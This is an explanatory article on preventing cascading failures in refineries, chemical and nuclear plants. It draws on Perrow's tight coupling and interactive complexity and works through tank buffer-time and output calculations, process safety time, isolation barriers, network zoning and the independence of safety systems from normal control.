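# Buffers and Isolation Against Cascading Failure in Complex Plants

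## What are tight coupling and buffers?

In refineries, chemical works and power stations, units feed, heat, power and control one another, so a fault in one unit can damage or disable others, sometimes before anyone in the control room understands it. Engineers call a sequence of failures a cascade when each failure causes the next or makes it more likely. Buffers are the stores, delays, barriers, separate equipment and physical distance that slow or stop a cascade.

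In a small plant, a reactor makes a liquid mixture, and a pipe carries it straight to a distillation column, a tall vessel that boils the mixture to separate its ingredients. If the reactor's feed pump breaks, the reactor stops, and soon no liquid enters the column. The column's heater keeps boiling the liquid left at the bottom, the level drops, and if nobody cuts the heat, the heater tubes run dry and overheat. The operators have perhaps a few minutes to trace the column's low level to a pump at the other end of the site before the pump's failure damages a second unit.

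Suppose a half-full tank sits between the two, holding thirty minutes' worth of feed for the column. When the same pump breaks, the column keeps running on liquid from the tank. The operators have half an hour to start a spare pump or, if that fails, to shut the column down in the right order. If the column stops first, the reactor can keep emptying into the empty half of the tank for a while. The tank delays the effect of a fault in one unit on the other, but it doesn't repair the fault.

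### Perrow's two dimensions

The usual terms for this difference come from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow (2012) recalled in *Getting to Catastrophe* that he began working on it when he wrote a position paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He borrowed the term "tight coupling" from mechanics, and *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes the definition as "no slack or buffer or give between two items". In a tightly coupled plant, according to *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), processes run very fast and nobody can turn them off, or operators cannot isolate the failed parts, or there is no other safe way to keep production going. A disturbance then spreads for at least some time whatever the operators do, and they may make it worse because they do not yet know what the problem is.

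Perrow's other dimension, interactive complexity, concerns which parts can affect which, and whether anyone foresaw it. He calls an interaction linear if it belongs to the expected production sequence, or if it falls outside that sequence but is plain to see. For example, a cable failing above a boiler counts as linear because a crane operator who sees it fail knows what will happen next. A complex interaction is hard to see or understand while it is happening. Either nobody planned it, or designers did but operators rarely encounter it and have forgotten it.

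The two-unit plant acquires some of this complexity if its designers try to save fuel by using the reactor's hot product to warm the liquid flowing from the tank to the column. Perrow (2001), in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, cites this kind of waste-heat recovery as what distinguishes a chemical plant from an assembly line. When the reactor stops, the tank still supplies liquid, but the liquid reaches the column cold. The operators see a temperature fault in the column and a flow fault in the reactor, and the panel may not show that the two have one cause. *Book Review*, an Ohio University course review of Perrow's book, likewise notes that when any heat exchanger serving two subsystems fails, it disrupts both at once and presents operators with two intermingled sets of symptoms.

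These distinctions are a matter of degree. Perrow stresses that linear interactions predominate in every system, even the most complex. *Book Review* suggests that a system prone to these accidents might have 90% linear interactions and a safer one 99%, though the figures are illustrative rather than measured.

For coupling, *Normal Accidents* sets out a table of contrasting tendencies, which runs in substance as follows.

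| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delays | The process cannot wait | The process can wait |
| Order of steps | Fixed | Open to change |
| Methods | Only one way to reach the goal | Alternative ways exist |
| Slack in supplies, equipment and staff | Little | Some |
| Buffers and redundancy | Only what designers put in deliberately | Often available by chance |
| Substitutes | Few, and planned in advance | Often available by chance |

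The last two rows matter most in practice. When something breaks in a loosely coupled system, people can improvise with equipment at hand. A tightly coupled system rarely allows time for this, and its fixed sequence leaves few openings, so recovery depends mostly on what people planned beforehand. Perrow's examples of such planning, from a nuclear plant, are emergency coolant pumps with their own supply of coolant and a wall between the reactor core and the source of coolant. He also observes that designers of loosely coupled systems tend to count on lucky improvisation as a safety margin, and so leave out even quite obvious safety devices.

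Perrow plots systems on a chart with interactions along one axis and coupling along the other. Four of them mark out its range:

- A dam is linear and tightly coupled. Engineers can understand a failure in one part of it, but they cannot isolate that part, and its failure brings on the failure of others.
- A university is complex and loosely coupled. A department can find a substitute for an absent teacher, a dean can delay or retract a bad decision, and students can take many courses in a different order. Unexpected interactions are even welcome there.
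- An assembly line is linear, since a failure halfway along will not combine in some surprising way with a failure near the end. On coupling it belongs towards the loose side when part-finished goods can wait between stations. *Book Review* treats a line that managers run for efficiency as tight, because it must respond promptly to a breakdown at any station.
- A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled. Its core goes on giving off heat for days after the chain reaction stops, so cooling cannot wait, and it is for systems in this corner of the chart that Perrow claims some accidents are inevitable.

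The two axes may not be fully independent. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that tightly coupled design leads to interactive complexity because a change in one part quickly affects many others. The dam suggests that this isn't always true, but the argument fits chemical plants. The pipe that carries waste heat between two units couples them more tightly and also adds a way for them to interact that operators may not expect.

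### The four paths of failure

A failure in one unit can harm another only if something passes between them or acts on both. This can be material, energy, a control signal, or a fault in supplies or surroundings that the units share.

*Normal Accidents* describes an accident in which leaking oil spread the failure from one part of a ship to another. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, going up the Mississippi near New Orleans, grazed a submerged wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The wreck cut a gash in the hull just where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat thinned it and made it flow faster, until it reached the seal around a shaft that passed through the wall into the engine room. There it evaporated into an explosive gas, which ignited. The tank and the engine room were close together but had no working connection that would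 have led anyone to expect this.

Later in the same accident, energy spread the damage. A trained fire crew boarded, opened a door and met a series of explosions. These came from three small, nearly empty gas cylinders just inside the door, which had burst in the heat. The crew believed that the oil was still producing gas, so they shut the door again and gave up on that part of the ship. Heat, blast and flying fragments can spread damage without a pipe, so one explosion can disable two subsystems that stand side by side.

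A control signal can cause harm if it is wrong or missing. *Book Review* recounts a 1978 incident at the Rancho Seco nuclear plant in California, where an operator changing a light bulb in a control panel dropped it and short-circuited some of the sensors and controls. The reactor shut down automatically, but without those sensors the operators could not tell what condition it was in. The inside of the steel reactor vessel cooled much faster than its outer layers, which put the vessel under considerable thermal stress.

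Shared supplies include electricity, cooling water and compressed air. At the North Anna plant in Virginia in 1980, by the same account, a janitor's shirt caught on the handle of a circuit breaker and cut the power to the mechanism that moves the control rods. The reactor shut itself down safely, but the incident shows how much can depend on a single breaker. Parts also share an environment. Perrow remarks that this gives even the most linear system at least one source of complex interactions, because the environment affects many parts at once. When several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason, engineers call this a common-cause failure (Perrow's term is "common-mode").

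### Which buffer interrupts which path

A temporal buffer is a store, spare capacity or a delay that gives time before a disturbance in one unit affects the next. Temporal buffers work best for material, since a tank can hold liquid and a warehouse can hold parts. They also work for some shared supplies. A battery can keep a unit running through a power cut, and a bottle of compressed air can keep a valve working after the main air line fails. A large mass of water also slows the passage of heat. Delaying a control signal can help or harm, because a delay before a command takes effect leaves time to catch a mistake, but a delay in an emergency shutdown signal uses up time the plant may not have. A store also doesn't filter what passes through it. If a reactor sends out contaminated liquid, a tank downstream still passes the contamination to the next unit, later and perhaps more dilute.

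Physical buffers are either barriers that block material, energy or signals, or equipment that units do not share. They can act on all four paths. A wall or seal blocks material, a blast wall blocks energy, separate wiring blocks signals, and a second power supply replaces a shared one. Some barriers are permanent. Others, such as a valve that shuts when a detector finds gas, close a path only after a fault appears. Both count as isolation. A barrier need not be strong everywhere. Perrow reports that builders at DuPont's nineteenth-century works on the Brandywine River in Delaware deliberately made the walls facing the river flimsy, so that the frequent explosions would vent over the water and spare the neighbouring powder sheds. Barriers are weakest at their openings. On the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, a shaft ran through the wall between the pump room and the engine room, and the fire spread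 through a key fire door that someone had tied open.

Distance is a spatial buffer against energy and material that escape into the open. It weakens heat, blast, fragments and toxic gas before they reach another unit. It also helps when units share surroundings, provided the trouble is local, such as a fire in one building. Distance does not stop a false reading from travelling along a wire, and two units at opposite ends of a site will still stop together if they depend on the same cooling water and it fails. Perrow lists "spatial segregation" as a feature of linear systems and proximity as a feature of complex ones, which means that moving units apart removes some unforeseen interactions as well as loosening the coupling.

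### Decoupling and redundancy

Decoupling is any design change that weakens, slows or removes one of these paths. People often confuse it with redundancy, which is extra equipment that can do the same job.

The owners of the pump that fed the reactor could install a second, identical pump next to it, on the same power cable and drawing through the same valve. If a bearing seized in the first pump, the second would take over and production would continue. But both pumps would stop delivering at once if the cable failed, a burst pipe flooded the room, or a fitter left the valve shut. Something similar happened at Three Mile Island, where both emergency feedwater pumps started as they should but ran against valves that maintenance workers had left closed. Putting the second pump in another room, with its own cable and valve, would add separation to the redundancy.

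Even with a second pump, the reactor and column would be as tightly coupled as before. If both pumps failed, a column without a tank would run dry just as quickly. Extra pumps make the first failure less likely but don't limit its effects as a tank does.

Failures with separate causes can also coincide. In 1980, at Indian Point Number 2 in New York, one of two sump pumps had a blown fuse and the other a stuck float, and staff assumed the warning light was faulty. According to *Book Review*, 100,000 gallons of water collected in the building over several days. Nothing in that account suggests the pumps shared a cause of failure, so it isn't clear that separating them further would have helped.

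Collins's blog review, *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, is about right that Perrow suggests reducing coupling but does not dwell on it. *Accidents, Normal* lists redesign for looser coupling as one option for the most dangerous systems, alongside scaling them back or abandoning them. *Getting to Catastrophe* argues for building systems from modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest. Dulac and colleagues therefore go too far when they complain that redundancy is the only engineering remedy Perrow considers. They list decoupling among the alternatives that need not make a plant more complicated.

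### Air traffic control, a system loosened on purpose

Perrow gives air traffic control as an example of successfully loosening tight coupling. In *Accidents, Normal*, he writes that it was more tightly coupled until separation rules and narrow routes became technically feasible and decoupled it "somewhat".

Dulac and colleagues describe how planners divide the airspace into sectors and each flight into phases, so that trouble in one sector has few ways to spread to the next. The only deliberate opening between sectors is the handover, in which one controller passes an aircraft to the next by a limited, controlled procedure. Some parts of the airspace are reserved for particular kinds of flying, which keeps pilots who navigate by sight away from those who fly on instruments. Controllers also keep ample space between aircraft. This spacing is both a spatial and a temporal buffer, because at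 a given speed, more distance between aircraft gives a controller more time to notice and correct a mistake. An on-board collision warning device provides the last protection if these measures fail.

Work on the ground is also divided. *Distributed cooperative problem solving* (2001), a book chapter on air traffic management, describes how the system splits the job of choosing safe routes and operating flights into separate tasks to reduce cognitive complexity. Each person then has less to keep in mind but depends on others for the rest.

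The degree of coupling in air traffic control is a matter of judgement. One school of researchers has cited it as a complex, tightly coupled system that has very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues reply that it is safe because its designers decoupled it. They argue from the design and do not compare accident rates before and after the change, but the features they list match the loose-coupling column of Perrow's table. Perrow is more cautious, and according to *Book Review*, airways are near the centre of his chart.

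Industrial plants can copy only part of this. Collins notes that decoupling looks difficult in most of the systems Perrow examines. An air traffic controller can slow an aircraft or send it on a longer route. Plant operators can rarely slow or divert a chemical reaction already under way, so designers have to provide the slack before the reaction starts.

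## How much time does a store or delay buy?

The volume in a tank changes at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow. While both flows stay constant, the level moves at a steady pace, and the time until the tank runs empty or full is

buffer time = usable volume ÷ difference between inflow and outflow.

A tank's usable volume is smaller than its total volume, because a pump needs some liquid above its inlet and operators must leave some room at the top. The usable volume is the liquid above the lowest safe level when the tank is draining, and the empty space below the highest safe level when it is filling.

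Suppose a tank with 60 cubic metres (m³) of usable volume stands half full between a reactor and a column, and both units normally run at 30 m³ an hour.

| Event | Inflow (m³/h) | Outflow (m³/h) | What runs out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor stops | 0 | 30 | 30 m³ of liquid | 1 hour |
| Column stops | 30 | 0 | 30 m³ of space | 1 hour |
| Reactor stops, column slows to 18 m³/h | 0 | 18 | 30 m³ of liquid | 1.67 hours |
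| Reactor drops to half rate | 15 | 30 | 30 m³ of liquid | 2 hours |

The operators gain 40 minutes without an extra tank by slowing the column, but they can slow it only to its lowest workable rate. *Optimal Intermediate Storage Level Design for Continuous Production Systems* includes such a limit in its model of units in series, where a unit shuts down once its throughput falls below a set minimum.

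### Stock for one unit, space for the other

The liquid in the tank feeds the column if the reactor stops, and the empty space holds the reactor's output if the column stops. A full tank would keep the column running for two hours after the reactor stopped, but the reactor would have to stop as soon as the column did. Keeping the tank half full is a reasonable compromise if neither unit takes priority.

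Zotică, Forsman and Skogestad (2022), in *Bidirectional inventory control with optimal use of intermediate storage*, give the rule that tanks upstream of the point where the plant fixes its production rate should stay nearly full, and tanks downstream nearly empty. For example, if a contract fixes the rate at which a column must deliver product, the tank before the column should be nearly full.

In a simulation, 1 m³ a minute flowed through three tanks in series, with volumes of 2.3, 4.2 and 6.4 m³. The controllers let each level fall from 90% to 10%. When the feed to the first tank dropped by half for 19 minutes, the flow of product from the last tank did not change, because the tanks could release 10.3 m³ between them, enough to cover a shortfall of 0.5 m³ a minute for almost 21 minutes.

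When the fault was nearer the product, there was less stock between them to maintain the flow. With the restriction after the first tank, product flow dipped about 18 minutes later, and with the restriction after the second tank it fell after about 10. If the flow halves in those cases too, the formula predicts 17 and 10 minutes.

The tanks also needed time to recover. After the feed fault ended, the upstream flows ran at their maximum, but the system was not ready for another fault until about half an hour later. Recovery can take much longer in a plant with little spare capacity. If the reactor in the 60 m³ example can supply at most 33 m³ an hour while the column takes 30, it needs ten hours to replace 30 m³ of stock. If a second stoppage came during those hours, the tank would hold less than an hour's supply for the column.

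### Letting the level move

Most tanks have an automatic controller that adjusts a valve to keep the level near a chosen value. If the controller reacts strongly, the tank no longer works as a buffer. When the reactor stops and the level drops slightly, the controller closes the outlet valve until outflow matches inflow, and the column loses its feed while the tank is still almost half full. *Utilize Process Capacity and Controller Tuning to Attenuate Process Variability* (2017), a conference abstract, warns that tuning can make a 10,000-gallon tank behave like a 100-gallon one. The trade magazine Chemical Processing calls tight level control "counterproductive" for a surge tank, which is a vessel that absorbs changes in flow.

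The alternative is averaging control, which lets the level vary within its alarm limits so that the outflow changes slowly. *Tuning Averaging Level Control Systems* (Praderio, 2010), by an engineer at ConocoPhillips, calls these two aims of level control entirely opposite. For averaging control, Zotică and colleagues cite a simple rule that sets the strength of the controller's response to the largest expected change in flow divided by the largest permitted change in level. In the example plant this is 30 m³ an hour divided by 30 m³, so the controller reduces the outflow by 1 m³ an hour for every cubic metre the tank loses.

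If the reactor stops under a controller that follows only this rule, the outflow falls gradually, to about 18 m³ an hour after 30 minutes and 11 after 60. That suits a column that can reduce its throughput smoothly. A column that shuts down below 18 m³ an hour would trip after about 31 minutes, even though the same tank could have fed it at full rate for an hour.

The right tuning depends on what the tank is for. Lindholm, Forsman and Johnsson (2010), in *A General Method for Defining and Structuring Buffer Management Problems*, sort tanks by whether they separate production units or reduce variations in flow. The tanks in the three-tank scheme separate production units. Their controllers hold the flow steady while the levels fall or rise, and react strongly only near the upper and lower limits.

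### When repairs take an unpredictable time

An hour of cover is enough only if the repair takes less than an hour. Reliability engineers often assume that repair times follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance that a repair lasts longer than time *t* is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average repair time. With an average of 2 hours, the chance of a repair outlasting one hour is e^(−0.5), or 61%, so the half-full tank would fail to cover most stoppages.

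To cut that figure to 5%, the plant needs 2 × ln 20, or about 6, hours of cover on each side. At 30 m³ an hour, this means 180 m³ of liquid to protect the column and 180 m³ of empty space to protect the reactor. The total is 360 m³, six times the volume of the original tank. Cutting the figure to 1% takes about 9.2 hours on each side and 553 m³ in total.

The exponential assumption treats a repair that has lasted an hour as no nearer its end than one that has just begun. For routine jobs, this exaggerates the number of very short and very long repairs. *Modeling for Non-exponential Production Systems Using Parts Flow Data* (2024) replaces the exponential with the gamma distribution, a more flexible family that includes it as a special case. Suppose repairs still average 2 hours but follow a gamma distribution with a standard deviation of 1 hour. Then 86% of them outlast one hour of cover,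 so the small tank covers fewer stoppages. But 3.9 hours on each side, or about 233 m³ in all, is now enough to cover 95% of stoppages. Using a plant's own maintenance records could therefore change the required tank size by more than a third.

### What a store does for output

A tank can also raise average output over years of stoppages. If the reactor and the column are each available 90% of the time and fail independently, a plant without a store can produce only when both are working, which is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. An unlimited store raises output to 90%, because neither unit has to stop during the other's repairs. No tank can raise it further, because each unit is still out of action 10% of the time.

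The theory of production lines covers the range between these limits. *Performance evaluation of a production line operated under an echelon buffer policy* (2019) lists Buzacott's 1967 and 1971 papers among the earliest on the subject in English. A machine is "starved" when it could run but has nothing to work on, and "blocked" when it could run but has nowhere to put its output. Gershwin's MIT lecture slides, *Single-part-type, multiple stage systems* (2016), explain that a disturbance spreads in both directions, immediately without a buffer and after a delay with a finite one. An unlimited buffer delays starvation downstream and prevents blockage upstream.

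Buzacott's formula for a line with no buffers gives slightly more than 81%. It takes each machine's ratio of average repair time to average running time between failures, adds these ratios to 1, and divides 1 by the total. A unit that is 90% available with 2-hour repairs runs for 18 hours between failures, so its ratio is 1/9. For two such units the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 2/9), or 81.8%. The result is above 81% because idle machines cannot fail in Buzacott's model, so the column cannot fail while it waits for the reactor to be repaired.

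For a finite tank, Gershwin notes that an exact solution exists only for two-machine lines. One version treats the material as a continuous flow, which suits liquids. Let *p* be the number of failures per running hour, *r* the number of repairs per hour of downtime, and *n* the tank's size in hours of normal flow. For two identical units, the fraction of time that the column is fit to run but starved works out at

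*s* = 2*p* ÷ [*n*(*p* + *r*)² + 2(*r* + 2*p*)],

and output as a share of full production is (1 − *s*) × *r* ÷ (*r* + *p*). With *p* = 1/18 and *r* = 1/2, the results for the example plant are as follows.

| Tank size | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8% |
| 60 m³ | 84.6% |
| 120 m³ | 85.9% |
| 360 m³ | 88.0% |
| 720 m³ | 88.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.0% |

The first 60 m³ of tank capacity recovers a third of the production that any tank could save. Going from 360 to 720 m³ adds less than one percentage point. So a tank too small to cover most individual repairs can still pay for itself, while a very large one is hard to justify on production alone.

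Longer lines gain more from buffers. Gershwin describes a line of 20 machines, each of which alone would produce 95% of full output. Without buffers, the line produces only 48.7%. With 430 storage spaces divided among the 19 gaps between machines, it produces 88%. Each gap has about 23 spaces on average, enough for about 23 minutes of work at full speed, which is roughly twice the average repair time of 10.5 minutes.

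The buffer space a line needs also depends on whether failures are frequent or long. If one machine fails twice as often, the line needs 485 spaces to meet the same target. If the machine fails at the original rate but takes twice as long to repair, the line needs 523, although the machine's availability is about the same in both cases. Longer repairs require more space because a buffer can absorb many short stoppages completely, but a long one exhausts it.

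Such a line has too many possible states for anyone to calculate it exactly. With room for ten parts in each gap, 20 machines have about 6.4 × 10²⁵. Analysts instead use decomposition. They approximate the line as a series of imaginary two-machine lines and adjust these until the flow through each buffer matches the flow through its neighbours. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) reports that decomposition and related approximations are still the main methods for lines with unreliable machines.

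Process plants are harder to model because their units differ from one another and often share supplies. *An efficient method for optimal design of large-scale integrated chemical production sites* considers parallel units and intermediate storage as ways to stop one process failure from disrupting a whole site. Sharda and Bury (2011), in *Best Practices for Effective Application of Discrete Event Simulation*, simulated a Dow chemical plant with about 40 subsystems and more than 250 types of component failure. Equipment failures had caused 36% of the plant's production losses. Sharda and Bury removed one type of failure at a time to see which mattered most. They didn't vary the plant's two intermediate stores, so the results don't show how much output those stores saved.

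Losing the steam supply can stop an entire plant, which breaks the assumption that units fail independently. A tank between a reactor and a column saves no production while both are waiting for steam. If the supply has only weakened, stored liquid can still help. Lindholm, Johnsson and colleagues studied this in *Reducing Revenue Loss Due to Disturbances in Utilities Using Buffer Tanks*, at a site of the Swedish company Perstorp where managers must decide how to divide scarce steam or cooling water among production areas. An area with a well-filled tank after it can give up its share for a while without stopping the areas that depend on it.

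### Why output is not safety

These percentages measure only production. In Gershwin's model, a starved machine sits idle, but a starved column with its heater still on can burn out its heater tubes. The model also treats an orderly shutdown and a damaging one of the same length as equal losses.

Availability and safety can conflict. A shutdown system that trips on a false alarm lowers availability, although it may harm nobody. If managers switch that system off, the plant will have high availability until a real fault occurs. A larger tank raises output in every row of the table, but it also holds more material that could burn or poison people if it escaped. To judge safety, the designer has to compare how long the plant takes to reach a safe state with how long the fault takes to do damage.

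### Process safety time and the response budget

Whether a store or delay buys enough time depends on the process safety time and the time that people or equipment need to respond. The process safety time starts when something fails in the process or its control system and ends when the hazardous event would occur if no protective function acted. This definition comes from *Process Safety Time* by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, and follows the international standard IEC 61508.

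Operators must detect a fault, diagnose it, decide what to do and act. Suppose the column's heater tubes run dry 5 minutes after its feed stops, and operators need 5 minutes to detect a reactor fault, 15 to diagnose it, 5 to decide and 15 to act. Their response takes 40 minutes, far longer than the 5 available without a tank. An hour of stored feed extends the process safety time to 65 minutes, which gives the operators enough time to respond.

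The operators can cope only if they learn of the fault early. An alarm on the reactor's outflow would sound almost at once. If the only alarm is on the tank and sounds when 10 m³ of liquid remains, they hear it 40 minutes after the reactor stops. That leaves them 25 minutes for a response that takes 40. At the Texas City refinery in 2005, operators overfilled a column for hours because they did not know its true level. The tank delays only faults that pass through it to the column. If the column's own heating valve sticks open, stored feed may do nothing to delay the damage.

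Where people are too slow, designers use a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves kept separate from normal control. Cenosco's *Verifying SIF Response Time*, a software handbook, adds the response times of the slowest sensor, logic unit and final device, such as a valve, and checks that the total is shorter than the process safety time. If the sensor takes 5 seconds, the logic 1 and the valve 24, the total is 30 seconds, well within the column's 5 minutes.

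That comparison can mislead because the system acts only once a measurement reaches the trip point, which may be well after the fault begins. The *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a refining trade magazine, therefore divides the process safety time into the time before the trip point and the time after it. If the column's level takes 4 of the 5 minutes to fall to the trip point, the system has 60 seconds left to act. The consultancy Kenexis similarly considers the standard definition only partly helpful for specifying equipment and proposes a separate "Maximum Equipment Response Time".

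Designers also need a margin. The Instrumentation Tools forum post *Interlock System Response Time* recommends that a system finish within half its allotted time, though this is a rule of thumb, not a tested limit. The 30-second response would just meet it. Dearden, in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, notes that equipment slows as it ages, especially a valve or temperature probe in a fluid that leaves deposits, and advises designers to allow for this over the system's whole service period. If the column's valve slowed from 24 seconds to 60, the total response would take 66 seconds, and the tubes would run dry before the heat was off.

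### How long nuclear plants must manage alone

Nuclear regulators set a minimum period in which a plant must protect itself without operator action. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) currently uses about 30 minutes. For faults that develop faster than this, ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) expects safety systems to start automatically and be large enough to work alone for the whole period. One of its examples is a temporal buffer, a supply of cooling water large enough that nobody has to start anything early on.

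ONR states that the 30 minutes are a design principle, not a measurement of how long operators take. The principle assumes that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. If analysis shows that diagnosis and planning need 40 minutes, the safety case must use 40. The designer then adds the time to carry out the action and must show that the operators finish before the last moment at which the safety system can start and still make the plant safe. During the 30 minutes, operators may start a safety system, but they should not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly.

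Regulators differ on when the period starts. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts 30 minutes from the initiating event, while ONR counts them from the moment the operators receive a signal that the plant needs protection. If a fault stays hidden for ten minutes, ONR's version requires the plant to cope for 40 minutes from the start of the fault.

For work outside the control room, ONR cites guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency that suggests 60 minutes as a possible minimum. ONR warns that even this may be too short, because after half an hour of diagnosis someone still has to pass on the instruction, walk to the equipment and operate it. It accepts less than 30 minutes for some simple tasks, such as a crane driver stopping the crane when an alarm sounds.

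Some reactor designs aim for far longer. *EPRI ALWR*, from What is Nuclear, reproduces requirements from a 1999 revision of a document by the Electric Power Research Institute, which is funded by electricity companies. These requirements apply to "passive" reactors, which cool themselves mainly by gravity and natural circulation instead of powered pumps. Such a plant must keep its core within regulatory limits for at least 72 hours without manual action, even if it loses all alternating-current power.

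Seventy-two hours is 144 times the 30-minute period. At a constant 30 m³ an hour, covering it would take 2,160 m³ of stock on one side of a tank. A reactor's heat output, however, falls steeply after shutdown, so each hour of cooling uses less water than the one before. The 72-hour requirement assumes the initiating event plus one further failure. It does not ensure that the core will stay protected for that long if several safety systems fail together.

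## How do barriers and separate equipment contain a failure?

A tank only delays the spread of a failure, but a barrier can stop it if the barrier is shut when the failure arrives and nothing gets around it. Unlike a wall, a barrier that acts on demand also needs a way to detect the fault and a part that moves.

### Liquids and gases

Suppose the pipe from the tank to the column breaks while the tank holds 30 m³ of flammable liquid, and the liquid escapes at 2 m³ a minute. If nobody intervenes, the tank empties in 15 minutes. An emergency isolation valve at the tank outlet shuts when a gas detector, a fire detector or an operator's button triggers it. If detection and closing together take a minute, 2 m³ escapes. If a worker has to walk to the valve and turn a handwheel, that might take ten minutes, leaving 20 m³ on the ground, perhaps burning around the valve.

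In a common design, compressed air holds a shutoff valve open against a spring, so the valve closes by itself if fire burns through the air line. Other faults are harder to notice. A valve that has stood open for a year can stick, and dirt on its seat can keep it from sealing. A full test interrupts production, so many plants move the valve only partway, which confirms that it isn't stuck but doesn't test whether it seals.

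A non-return valve needs no detector because forward flow pushes its flap open and reverse flow pushes it shut. It can keep hot liquid in a pressurised column from running back into the tank when the feed pump stops. Grit can hold the flap ajar without anyone knowing, and the valve does not stop a leak downstream of it.

A bund, a permanent wall around one or more tanks, can contain liquid that escapes. Designers often size it to hold 110% of the largest tank's capacity. It fails if someone drains off rainwater and leaves the drain open, or if a tank splits suddenly and the liquid surges over the wall. It doesn't hold back vapour, and a burning pool inside it heats every tank that shares it.

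### Fire and blast

Tanks need vents, and a flame outside can travel through a vent to the vapour inside. A flame arrester is a pack of narrow metal channels that absorbs heat from the flame until it goes out. It works without a trigger, but dirt can block it, and the tank may then buckle when liquid is pumped out because no air can get in. A flame that burns steadily against the metal can eventually heat the far side enough to ignite the vapour there. A flame that has accelerated along a pipe can also pass through an arrester that would stop a slower flame.

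Fire walls are rated by how long they withstand a standard test fire, while blast walls must withstand a pressure pulse that lasts a fraction of a second. A wall designed for one hazard may not withstand the other. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, an explosion broke through walls that engineers had designed only for fire.

A wall is weakest at its openings, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects the seals around pipes and cables to have the same fire rating as the wall. NRC inspectors found that some plants had installed fire barriers without a technical basis. The NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* includes a study of how barriers that fail early would affect the risk of core damage. A wall with a doorway also depends on the door closing when needed, which takes either a person or a smoke detector and release mechanism that both work.

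### Electricity and other shared supplies

A circuit breaker opens when the current through it exceeds a set limit. If the column's pump motor develops a short circuit, the motor's own breaker should open before the building's main breaker. Otherwise the fault also cuts power to the reactor. Engineers therefore set the breakers nearest the equipment to act fastest. A breaker can still fail to open if its contacts have welded together, if someone has set its limit too high, or if the fault draws too little current to trip it.

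The separation between power supplies is always in place, so nothing has to trigger it. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) has eight emergency diesel generators at its Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, four on each side of the reactor building. TVA says no single fire can affect the power and control cables of both groups, so at least four generators would remain available wherever a fire broke out.

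Separate equipment can still fail together if it shares a cable route or location. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Division of Operating Reactors* (1976) noted that the power cables for Browns Ferry's three electric fire pumps ran through one tunnel. A fire there could have stopped all three pumps. TVA agreed to add a diesel-driven pump at another location, with a different water source. At Fukushima in 2011, floodwater disabled backup generators and switchgear together because many were in low-lying rooms.

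### Signals and network zones

Separate wiring blocks unwanted signals, but most plants now send measurements and commands over computer networks. Plants usually protect their operational technology (the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment) by dividing the network into zones. Under IEC 62443, a series of international security standards, each zone contains equipment with similar security needs, and traffic passes between zones only through controlled connections. A firewall on each connection passes messages on an approved list and drops the rest. Where readings only need to go out, a one-way link can carry them without letting commands in.

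The filtering is permanent, and staff can also cut a connection when they detect an intrusion. A zone fails if someone carries a laptop across its boundary, or if the approved list grows until it permits nearly everything. An approved message can also carry a wrong value. If the firewall lets an office computer send production targets to the column, it may pass an absurd target unless something else checks it.

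Linkov and Kott (2018), in *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience*, doubt that strengthening connected systems against known threats can protect them. They argue that the only true defence would be to keep systems off the internet, and since few systems are still isolated, they want a larger share of spending to go to recovery. Their argument is about computer systems in general, but a valve controller needs far fewer connections than an office does, so zones are more practical in a plant. A determined attacker can still get through them. In 2017, intruders in the network of a Saudi petrochemical plant reached the safety controllers and tried to alter their programs.

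### Why safety systems stay apart from normal control

Suppose the sensor used for the column's ordinary level control sticks at a normal reading about once in ten years, and the controller then lets the column run dry. A safety instrumented system with its own sensor should cut the heat. If that system fails 1% of the times it is needed, the heater tubes burn out from this cause about once in 1,000 years. If the safety system instead relies on the same stuck sensor, it won't cut the heat, and the tubes burn out about once in ten years.

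IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, requires normal control to be separate and independent enough that its failure does not compromise the safety system. The two may share some devices, but the standard rules out sharing a device if a single failure of that device could both create a danger and disable the protection against it, unless an analysis shows that the remaining risk is acceptable.

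For the column, this affects every part of the system:

- **Sensors.** The safety system needs its own level sensor, preferably on its own connection to the vessel, because a plug of solids in a shared connection would blind both. A sensor that works on a different principle also avoids a shared design fault.
- **Logic.** A separate controller makes the decision. It may send readings to the control room, but normal control should not be able to change its settings. This matters just as much if an AI system takes over normal control.
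- **Valves.** The ordinary heating valve may itself have stuck open, so the safety system needs another valve to close.
- **Power.** Most safety valves close when they lose electricity or air. If a device needs power to reach its safe state, it also needs a reliable backup and an alarm that reports when the supply is lost.
- **Maintenance.** A technician who calibrates both sensors against the same faulty gauge makes both wrong. Plants can reduce this risk by having different people do the work on different days.

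### What a second valve is worth

Similar reasoning applies within the safety system. Suppose the heating line has two isolation valves in series, and closing either one stops the heat. Each fails to close on 1% of demands. If the failures are independent, both valves fail on 1% of 1% of demands, or one in 10,000.

Real valves may share a manufacturer, an air supply, a dirty fluid and a maintenance crew. Reliability engineers often represent this with a "beta factor" (β), the share of each valve's failures that come from a cause that disables both. If *p* is the chance that one valve fails, the chance that both do is approximately

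βp + [(1 − β)p]².

With *p* = 1% and β = 5%, the shared part is 0.05% and the independent part is about 0.009%. The total is 0.059%, or about one in 1,700, roughly six times what it would be if all failures were independent. Most of the total comes from shared causes, although they account for only one in twenty individual failures.

| Arrangement | Share of failures in common | Chance that all valves fail |
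|---|---|---|
| Two valves | None | 0.010% |
| Two valves | 2.5% | 0.035% |
| Two valves | 5% | 0.059% |
| Two valves | 10% | 0.108% |
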